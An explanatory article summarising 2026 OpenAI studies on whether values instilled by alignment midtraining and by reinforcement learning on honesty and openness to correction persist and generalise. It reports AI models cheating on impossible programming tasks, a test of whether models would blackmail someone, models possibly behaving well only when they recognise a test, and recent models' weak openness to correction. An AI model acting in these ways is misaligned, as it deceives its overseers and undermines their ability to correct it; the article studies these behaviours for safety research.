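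A larger experiment found that values taught early can lose their influence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Before training it to reason, researchers gave one copy 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that chose to behave well, and another copy documents about systems that behaved badly. A third copy received neither set.

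After the reasoning training, the copies still differed in the expected order on questions that resembled the documents. In ordinary conversation, the copies with good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and on one test the copy with bad examples did better. On tests where the models carried out tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. The specific lessons had faded, but the models had not become generally worse, since scores rose during the reasoning training on every conversation test except one that measured whether the model would blackmail someone. The researchers left out the usual safety training, so a commercial model might keep either more or less of what it learned early than these copies did.

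### Teaching good behaviour

If a narrow bad habit can spread, a good one might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

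In another run, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model also avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks more often, 40% of the time compared with about 14% for the ordinary model. The researchers found no loss of skill. The model with all the traits solved 30.5% of a set of realistic software problems, and the ordinary model solved 23.4%. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the gains in behaviour disappeared, so the original rewards seem to have caused them.

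This is good evidence that values and skills can improve in the same training, but the evidence that the values then last is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and checked how far the bad behaviour spread. On a general test of misalignment, a model with the beneficial training lost 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. A large amount of it might make behaviour harder to change whatever it rewards, and the researchers accept that their comparison can't rule this out.

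A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real users, which should look less like a test. The beneficial model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. So part of the improvement seems to carry over to ordinary use, though the gain there may be smaller than the headline figure.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested OpenAI's already released models on seven of the traits. The overall score improved from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. But these scores compare different models rather than one model before and after it became more capable, so they don't show that any values survived the change. Recent models remained relatively weak on openness to correction, a trait that developers especially depend on if they plan to fix bad values by retraining.
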